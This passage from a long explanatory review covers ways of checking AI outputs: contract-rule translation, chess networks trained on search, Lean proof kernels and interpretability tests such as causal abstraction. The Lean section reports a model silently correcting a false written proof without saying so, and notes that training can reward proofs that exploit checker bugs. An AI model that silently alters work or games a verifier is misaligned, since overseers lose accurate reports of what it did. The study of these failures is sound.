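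Li and colleagues measured the effect of the source check separately, on questions about whether a contract supports a given statement. With a DeepSeek model, 252 wrong answers remained after the two readings agreed. Checking the facts against the contract again withheld 63 of these, along with 51 correct answers. The check is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as no answer (114 withheld answers divided by 63 avoided errors). With Seed 2.0 Lite, it withheld only 8 wrong answers and 14 correct ones.

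### Whether the rules match the text

A computer can't execute the text of a contract, so there is no explicit model to check the translation against exactly. An error could get through, for example, in the logistics agreement's table of fuel surcharges. The surcharge is 1 percent when diesel costs $2.00 a gallon, 22 percent at $4.10 and 27 percent at $4.50. It typically rises by one percentage point for every 10 cents. A translation that applied this pattern throughout would be right at $4.10 but would give 26 percent instead of 27 at $4.50.

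The engine rejects overlapping brackets and warns about gaps, but this table would have neither. As Sójka and Kowalczyk point out, a translation error repeats on every transaction until someone corrects it. The same consistency means one correction fixes all later transactions.

Sójka and Kowalczyk also have a language model write test cases from the text of each clause, and a legal engineer compares the program's calculations with the contract. The test cases could contain the same misreading as the program, and they treat human review as mandatory. They don't report how often the reviewers find errors. The 99.5 percent figure describes contracts that had been through this process, so the language model's first translations could be much less accurate.

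CPUNeSy has a similar weakness, because its source checker for contracts is also a language model and can misread a passage in the same way as the first model. In its medical tests, all 55 calculators gave the right result when they received the right inputs, so the remaining errors came from extracting those inputs from patients' notes. With DeepSeek, two readings agreed on 733 answers, and 35 of these were wrong.

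Requiring agreement helps only if the readings make different mistakes. On the legal questions, an older DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-72B each often made the same mistake twice. Counting withheld answers as errors, CPUNeSy's accuracy with each model was 7.9 percentage points lower than that model's best result without the solver.

Programs can check the structure of rules more reliably than their meaning. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports that static checks, which analyse rules without running them, found every planted structural fault. In sets of 64 rules, language models reviewing the code or prompts succeeded in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases when the fault was a rule that could never apply. But a rule can pass static checks and still set the wrong surcharge. The study also had a language model draft a rule from one policy sentence five times, and all five final versions passed six hidden test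 cases. This is encouraging, but six cases, like DreamCoder's examples, cannot show that a rule is right for every input.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) translates an organization's policies into logical rules and uses a language model to answer true-or-false questions about each document. When a test shows that the system missed a violation it was meant to catch, a language model works out whether the rule or the reading of the document was wrong, and repairs that part. This repair requires someone to have already identified the violation.

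Another approach is to translate the rules back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original text. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) does this for rules about who may use which data. Its strict format guarantees that every complete set of rules compiles and that each rule stays linked to its source sentence. The remaining mistakes are "errors of reading, not of format". Formal mathematics has the same problem, since a correct proof may prove a different statement from the one intended. The evidence for the back-translation check is limited, because the researchers devised five of the six kinds of error themselves.

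Checking only the final answers can also miss errors in reading, as it did with the swapped digits in addition. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) therefore checks the intermediate findings too. It encodes a Dutch insolvency rule under which certain transactions that harm creditors can be undone, and a language model decides from the facts of a case whether each legal criterion is met. The researchers compared both these decisions and the verdicts with hand-made annotations of court judgments. A system that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons would score lower on this test, but someone has to annotate every judgment, and the test covered only ten.

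## Chess and formal proof, where networks learn from the results of search

The rules of chess determine the value of every position, and a computer could in principle find it by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. There are far too many to follow, so chess programs search some of them and estimate the rest. A network can train on the results of these searches and learn to reproduce much of what they find without searching.

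### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced a training method called expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. In each round, a fast network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a slow tree search (the expert), and the search then uses the improved network to choose which continuations to explore. The two complement each other because, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, a network can generalize across positions, while a search finds a strong move in one position but its result doesn't carry over to other positions.

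DeepMind's AlphaZero uses the same cycle. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, knew only the rules, and within 24 hours played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human. It plays against itself and learns as follows:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move and a prediction v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
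2. The search explores continuations many times over. It favours moves that have a high p, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried.
3. The share of visits that each move received, π, becomes the improved set of move probabilities. The program uses it to choose a move.
4. When the game ends with result z, the network trains to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

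Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the training penalty is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search begins with the first move but finds that this move loses a knight three moves later. After 100 visits, split 20, 75 and 5 between the moves, the network is trained towards 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. In similar positions it will then favour the second move immediately, and the search can look further ahead.

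The second part of the penalty was also used to train the alarm network. Here it doesn't lead towards an exact answer, because AlphaZero's network trains on the move probabilities that the search produces, which are usually better than the network's own but can be wrong. Of the network's training targets, only the result of the finished game comes directly from the rules.

### A chess player without search

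AlphaZero still searches whenever it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken one machine about 24 years to compute.

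Their largest network has 270 million parameters. It reads a position and a candidate move, and estimates the chance of winning by assigning a probability to each of 128 ranges between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies. Almost every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data, so memorization can't explain how well the network plays.

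In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against programs, its rating was only 2299. The Stockfish version that labelled the data was rated 2713, also against programs, so its rating should be compared with the 2299 rather than the 2895. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between engines and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was correct.

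| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, predicted results only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
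| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The network is rated 412 points below the Stockfish version that trained it, so Stockfish should score about 91 percent of the points in games between them. The network failed about 460 of the 10,000 puzzles, compared with about 20 for Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach" and suspect that closing the gap may take a better architecture rather than a larger network.

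Some of the network's weaknesses come from its inputs and labels. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it can repeat moves and draw a game it was winning. The labels also give every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it takes two moves or twelve, so training on them doesn't teach the network to finish the game.

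The labels are imperfect too. They come from searching each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which adds up to about 1.5 seconds for a position with about 30 moves. Stockfish is 224 points stronger when it searches the whole position for 1.5 seconds, because it can spend less time on bad moves. Even a network that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore be weaker than Stockfish searching this way.

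Without search, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, played better than the network trained on Stockfish's labels. Leela differs from that network both in learning from its own games and in receiving the history of the current game as input, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Search raised the ratings of Leela and AlphaZero by more than 400 points each, even though their networks had been trained on the results of search.

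### Why checking a move means searching again

Suppose a network recommends a move because it leads to a forced checkmate. Proving this requires an answer to every reply the opponent could make, not just a single line of play. If the opponent has 30 replies each time, a mate in three moves requires 30 × 30 = 900 lines, and a mate in ten requires 30^9, or about 20 trillion. Checks often leave the opponent few legal replies, which makes some proofs much shorter, but most positions have no forced mate short enough to prove this way. A proof that the move is the best one would also have to cover every alternative move.

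The practical way to check a chess move is to search again. If Stockfish searches for longer and still ranks the move first, that is good evidence for the move but not proof, because the engine relies on estimates where its search stops. Positions with only a few pieces left are the exception, because people have computed tables of their exact results. The full game has far too many positions for such a table.

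### Looking ahead inside Leela

A network that plays well without search might still consider future moves within its single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's move-choosing network. This network is a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can tell which square each internal value belongs to.

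Jenner and colleagues used tactical puzzles with one clearly best line. If the line ends two moves later with a rook on h4, for example, then h4 should matter to the choice of the first move only if the network is looking ahead. They changed the network's internal values for individual squares and found that the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the output. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal values predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

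These results apply to positions chosen because they call for look-ahead, so they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. It also found that this behavior depends strongly on the position.

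Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network favours the correct move at an intermediate layer and then drops it. The look-ahead still operates in these puzzles, but learned preferences for moves that are usually good override it, so finding the look-ahead isn't enough to predict the network's move.

### A three-line proof in Lean

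Finding a mathematical proof can also take an enormous search. But a finished proof needs no search to check, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or it doesn't. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to do this. The following example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
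    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `by` is the statement. It takes two whole numbers, m and n, each of which is twice some whole number (∃ means "there exists"), and asserts that m + n is also twice some whole number. The last three lines are the proof:

1. Take a number a for which m = 2a, and call this equation `ha`.
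2. Take a number b for which n = 2b, and call this equation `hb`.
3. Offer a + b as the number c. It remains to show that m + n = 2(a + b). Substituting `ha` and `hb` turns the left side into 2a + 2b, and the distributive law, `Nat.mul_add`, turns the right side into the same thing.

Lean expands these lines into a longer proof that names the rule used in every step. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each rule applies and that the result is exactly the stated theorem. If the third line used a + a instead, the two sides would be 2a + 2b and 2a + 2a, and Lean would reject the proof. The kernel's check is the same whether a person, a network or a random generator wrote the lines.

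### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. A position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and a move is a line of proof. After the first line of the example, the known facts are that m = 2a and that n is even, and the goal is unchanged. The network proposes possible next lines. Lean runs each one and returns either an error or a new list of facts and goals, and the search continues from the promising lists. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and the network can train on it.

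Unlike a move that a chess search prefers, a finished proof is a correct example. It may be clumsy, but it proves its theorem.

To get enough training problems, the system automatically translated mathematical statements into Lean, producing 80 million problems according to Nature Asia (2025). A bad translation does little harm during training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translations had to be right, so people wrote them by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal.

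### From three lines to 43 million

By 2026, language models were writing proofs on a much larger scale. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected its translation into Lean to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running its Claude model completed the translation in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

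The agents divided the work by stating theorems first and proving them later. This let an agent prove one theorem by assuming others that were still open, but if an assumed theorem was false, all the work built on it could be wasted, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before work began. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, but another agent computed that case and found a counterexample. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives this and other examples from the agents' notes. A mistaken approval could not have put a false theorem into the finished proof, because the agents would still have had to prove that theorem.

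Anthropic then rebuilt the whole proof as a single project, which takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. At thirteen million lines, the proof is a long certificate, but checking it is mechanical, while finding it took many agents days of work and drew on thousands of pages of earlier mathematics.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof more than three times as long, covering the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026)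 reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by company staff, translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The translation exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 needed more attention. The most serious, which human readers had missed for 40 years, concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49), and Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a new theorem that fills the gap. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true although Walter's proof was wrong.

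### How far to trust the kernel

When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms the proof uses. Lean has three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. A proof can also add its own axioms, so a careful reader has Lean list the ones it uses.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows why a proof's list of axioms needs checking. Lean can speed up a calculation by running it as compiled code, but for one unusual operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's own definition. Trail of Bits, a security firm, used the two answers to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, but the list of axioms included one beyond the standard three, which told Lean to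 trust the compiled code. Anthropic's build fails if the list contains any extra axiom.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. Both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* Release notes from Lean (2026) explain that the file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in Nanoda. The developers of both have since fixed them.

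Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, because two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof, but less well against a file designed to fool both. This matters for networks that learn from a checker's verdicts, because training rewards a proof that exploits a bug as much as a genuine one. Once the bug in the kernel is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs, and false ones that depended on the bug will fail.

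### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with a subtraction can mean something different in Lean than in a textbook. In one small case, the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* checked 26 of its own Lean files with six kernels. All six accepted every file, but 13 statements on the website's pages claimed more than the files proved.

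The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it takes one line and uses only basic arithmetic. A separate program confirmed that Anthropic's version matches a reference statement. But Anthropic's agents proved several famous intermediate results, such as Ribet's theorem, only in the special cases that the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it refers to 18 infinite families and 26 individual groups, and a reader has to trust the definition of each one.

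The difficulty is greatest when experts disagree about what would solve the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe nuclear forces, is mathematically well defined. Five outside physicists compared the Lean statement with a famous prize problem and accepted the proof as a solution to the problem's first half. Peter Woit of Columbia University rejects this description in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. Running the kernel again won't resolve the dispute, because it is about whether the theorem solves that half of the problem.

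### Whether the written proof is right

When a Lean proof accompanies an ordinary written proof, checking the Lean proof does not check the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one test, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This established the theorem, but the written proof still contained the wrong factors.

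They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One lemma in the written paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version needs m + 5, so its result is weaker. Both arguments add up infinitely many waves, but the paper has the terms shrink as the inverse cube of the wave's frequency, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative. Another estimate differs in both its result and its method.

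Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives, because Lean has checked only the version with five.

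Formalization also reveals errors in a published proof only if someone records where the Lean proof departs from it. Axiom's team kept such a record, which is how its work exposed errors. If a model repairs a mistake without reporting it, as it did with the cubic, nobody learns that the text was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did. *Unit* (2026) proposes making the comparison easier by giving each idea in the text one definition with the same name. Wherever the text uses a lemma, the formal proof must use the lemma of that name. A program can check the names, but a person still has to judge whether the definitions match.

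### Proofs that nobody has read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published about 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional proof, which he said would be too long for anyone to check. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof also had a written version of 1,147 pages, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

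Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true and to supply methods for other problems. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hard to read, partly because it is long. It was also published without comments, many of its lemmas have machine-generated names, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. Claude itself called the proof "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic thinks a formal proof shouldn't replace one that people can understand. But Computational Complexity (2026) describes researchers already using Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up properly.

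The finished file also doesn't show how the network found the proof, including the failed attempts and the reasons for choosing one route over another. Even the agents that wrote the Fermat proof had to reconstruct some of this afterwards. Hours after they had finished the part based on Barry Mazur's work, a human reviewer's remark led Claude to reread the theorems and work out which of Mazur's arguments the proof had used. It was one from 1977, not the 1978 argument that Claude believed people usually cite.

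## Reading a program out of a trained network and testing whether it is the real one

The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela is only part of how the network chooses a move. A complete description would be a program that a person can read and a computer can run. Researchers have tried to get such programs either by restricting a network before training so that its weights always correspond to a program, or by proposing a program for an ordinary trained network and testing whether the network's internal steps match the program's.

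### Transformers that convert into Python

Tracr turns programs in the language RASP into transformer weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, wanted to go in the opposite direction, from trained weights to a program. This is hard in an ordinary transformer because every layer adds its results to the same list of numbers, where they overlap. Friedman and colleagues therefore restricted the network:

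- The list consists of named variables, such as the letter at each position. Each layer writes its result to new slots and leaves the old ones alone.
- An attention head compares one variable at the current position with one variable at the other positions. A table states which values match, and the head copies a value from the closest matching position.
- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table that turns a few variables into one new variable.

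Gradient descent needs quantities that change gradually, but the choice of which variable a head reads is all-or-nothing. The network therefore uses mixtures of the options during training, and these become more concentrated on a single option as training goes on. At the end, only the most probable option remains for each choice, and a script writes each head and table as a Python function.

In one test, the input alternates letters and digits, as in "a1b2b2a", and the network has to output the digit that followed the final letter's earlier appearance, which is 1 here. One head in the trained network records at each position the character before it, so the position of the 1 records "a". Another head starts from the final "a", finds a position that recorded "a", and copies the 1 from there. The extracted program was right on every test example.

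The programs were tested on seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing. With short inputs, they got more than 99 percent of the output right on five of the tasks. Their lowest accuracy was 75.7 percent, for ranking symbols by how often they occur. Accuracy fell on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, since a person can write a perfect program of this type for many of the tasks.

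The code can also be readable without being sensible. One sorting program has about 300 lines and relies partly on rules of thumb. For example, one head checks whether the input contains a 1 and, if so, makes 1 a more likely answer at the first two positions.

### A program that counts to seven and answers six

A Transformer Program always passes the internal check, because its Python code performs the same steps as the finished network, but those steps may not solve the task. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (October 2026), Lee, Oozeer and Quirke examined whether they do on nine tasks. They counted how many whole answers were right, whereas earlier work had counted individual output positions. The table gives the best program for each task before they changed the training data.

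| Task | Positions correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram (count each value's occurrences) | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Matching brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Matching brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
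| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even the two perfect scores came from samples of inputs, and both programs turned out to make mistakes. Given six 3s, the sorting program returned a 1 and five 3s. The histogram program failed on seven copies of the number 4, where the right answer is 7 at every position. Its code counts the 4s correctly but can only output labels that appeared in the training data. The highest of those was 6, so it answers 6.

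Random tests rarely catch this. The inputs contain up to seven values drawn from six symbols, and only six of the 279,936 full-length inputs repeat a single symbol throughout. Lee and colleagues ran another histogram network on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors. In 36 of them, the largest count was six, which did have a label, so the missing label wasn't the only fault. After they added examples with large counts and retrained the network from five random starting points, all five networks were right on every input. Sorting was harder to repair, and only one network passed after about 30 attempts with different mixtures of training examples.

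In the ranking task, a correct count can lead to a wrong answer. For the input [1 3 4 3 4 4 4], the program should output [4 3 1] but outputs [4 4 1]. It chooses each number in the output by adding scores from many parts of the code. For the second position, all the parts except one give 3 a total score of 15.89 and 4 a total of 15.80, which favours 3, the correct answer. The remaining part correctly counts four 4s, but its learned weights subtract 8.58 from the score of 3 and only 1.45 from that of 4, so 4 wins. A person can follow this calculation for one input, but the whole program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its general method.

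The code also describes the network only after its choices have become all-or-nothing. At one point in training, an addition network that still used mixtures got 90.5 percent of answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2 percent. Reading that program reveals little about why the original network did well.

### Proofs for inputs of every length

Lee and colleagues could check only short inputs. For the double histogram, a logic solver took about 100 minutes to cover inputs of six values and did not finish within eight hours for seven, so they ran the program on all of those inputs instead. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, published in February 2026, describe a way to prove statements about inputs of any length. They use C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. Some researchers conjecture that it covers exactly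 the tasks that transformers can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones. The following program, in words, recognises correctly nested brackets:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Record a violation if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
4. At the end, accept the text if the two counts are equal and there has never been a violation.

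The text "][" has equal counts, but it fails because of a violation at the first character.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software, because good verification tools exist for it. The tools can prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, or find a text on which they differ. No method can settle every such question, so a check may never reach an answer.

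The system searches for a program by making small random changes to a candidate and usually keeping those that reduce the number of errors on a set of examples. For nested brackets, a search guided only by examples reached 99.5 percent accuracy on new examples. When the system also had a correct reference program, the verifier could return a counterexample after each failed attempt. After 21 rounds, the search found a program that matched the reference on texts of every length. This procedure succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within a limit of five minutes each.

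These programs come from direct search, not from a trained network. The proofs therefore don't show how any particular transformer works, and the strongest ones require a correct program that someone has already written.

### Sudoku rules that worked better than the network

SATNet is a network layer, introduced in 2019, that learns logical rules from solved puzzles. In a 4 × 4 Sudoku, it represents each cell by four true-or-false variables, one for each digit, for 64 in all. Training gives each pair of variables a weight that raises or lowers a solution's score when the two have the same value. To solve a puzzle, SATNet searches for the values with the highest score. It speeds up this search by replacing "true" and "false" with directions in space and rounding them at the end, so it sometimes misses the best solution.

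*Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) turned each of SATNet's weights into an explicit rule and replaced SATNet's search with an exact solver that used those rules. SATNet itself solved 99.89 percent of the test puzzles, and the solver with SATNet's rules solved all of them. The rules were also correct for all 85,632 of the 4 × 4 puzzles that have a single solution and no unnecessary clues.

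The improvement is small, about nine puzzles in the test set, but it shows that SATNet had learned the right rules and made mistakes in applying them. The decoded rules therefore do not predict the network's mistakes, because they give the right answer on those puzzles.

Reading the right part of the weights was essential. SATNet's designers had intended a different part, a table of clauses, to hold the rules. When Li and colleagues rounded the table's entries to make it readable, the result solved no test puzzles at any threshold they tried. When they wrote the true rules of Sudoku into the table, SATNet solved only 54 percent of puzzles.

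On ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku, SATNet solved 88.3 percent of puzzles. Its decoded rules contained hundreds of thousands of clauses, and exact solvers could neither verify them nor find an error within hours. Li and colleagues found that, in each puzzle SATNet got wrong, the rules gave the correct solution a better score than SATNet's answer. This suggests that the search was again at fault, but some other wrong grid might score better than the correct solution.

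### Swapping values inside an ordinary network

Most networks lack the restrictions that make weights easy to translate into a program, so a researcher instead proposes an algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. Correct outputs are not enough to show this, just as a correct sum does not establish symbol correctness in the digit-addition systems. Under the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm matches a network, or is a causal abstraction of it, if each of the algorithm's intermediate values corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing the value has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to that part.

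The standard test is an interchange intervention, which replaces an intermediate value with the value computed for another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then adds c.

| Input | S | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source: 6, 1, 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Base with S from the source | 7 | 11 |

The researcher runs the network on the source and records the internal value thought to hold S, then runs the network on the base, replacing the same internal value with the recorded one partway through. If the network follows the algorithm, the output should be 11. If the output stays at 9, the network does not use that value. If it becomes 14, the value probably holds the complete sum. If it becomes 10, the value may hold b + c, because 2 + (1 + 7) = 10.

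A swap using one pair of inputs could give the right output by chance, so researchers try many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

A network can get a perfect score without computing a + b separately. It might store a and b side by side and add all three numbers in its last step. Swapping the stored pair would then also give 6 + 1 + 4 = 11. To rule this out, one can look for a smaller part of the stored value that, when swapped, changes only a.

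In practice, a value is often spread over many neurons. Suppose two neurons hold 1 and 4 for the base and 5 and 2 for the source, and S is their sum. Replacing only one neuron would change S to 9 or 3 instead of the source's 7. We can instead describe the pair by its sum and difference, which amounts to rotating the axes. The base has a sum of 5 and a difference of 3. Replacing the sum with 7 and keeping the difference gives neurons of 2 and 5. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for a rotation that makes as many swaps as possible match the algorithm.

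### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if a given price was within a given range, and it was right 85 percent of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not show which one it used.

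| Intermediate value in the algorithm | Swaps that match | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range as a single unit | 72% | about 60% |

The middle column gives the best result over all the layers and text positions tested. Alpaca appears to check the two limits separately, and a swap can show this even when both original answers are no. For example, if the range is $1.30 to $8.55, the base price is $1.00 and the source price is $9.50, then the source is above the lower limit and the base is below the upper one. If the swap transfers only the result of the lower-limit check, the answer should become yes.

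The match also held in new situations. A rotation found with one fixed range matched 94 percent of swaps, and it matched 95 percent when Wu and colleagues changed the range. It still matched 83 percent when they put irrelevant text in front of the question, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

As a control, they ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. The best alignment matched 69 percent of swaps, barely above the 66 percent achieved by always giving the most common answer, and that figure fell to zero when they changed the setting. The evidence that Alpaca checks limits is therefore good, though the algorithm does not explain at least one swap in ten.

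### When the mapping does the computation

The rotation for Alpaca has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and the definition of causal abstraction allows mappings more complex than a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible mapping is allowed, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different internal states, that for every possible output each layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order for the algorithm's steps.

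For example, suppose the addition network actually computes b + c first and then adds a. Its internal state differs for every input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover a, b and c from it and calculate a + b. After a swap, the mapping has to turn a combination of S = 7 and c = 4 back into an internal state, and it can produce one that makes the network output 11. The output then matches the prediction, even though the mapping, rather than the network, computed a + b.

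Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such mappings. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100 percent of swaps, even though those models cannot complete the sentences. The theorem does not cover these models, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

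One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this restriction on the grounds that if a simple linear formula can recover a piece of information, later parts of the network can probably use it easily too. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the results of linear mappings also rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But small recurrent networks sometimes store information in ways that no linear mapping can separate, so the restriction may miss steps that a network actually carries out. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only where there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

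*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter version that also limits the size of the mapping. Its linear maps cannot make any vector longer, so they cannot amplify faint signals.

Testing on new kinds of input is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, the mapping failed. The random network in the Alpaca study also failed on new settings, while Alpaca passed. These tests don't require assumptions about how a network stores information, but they can only rule out mappings that fail to generalise.

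### Links that the network does not use

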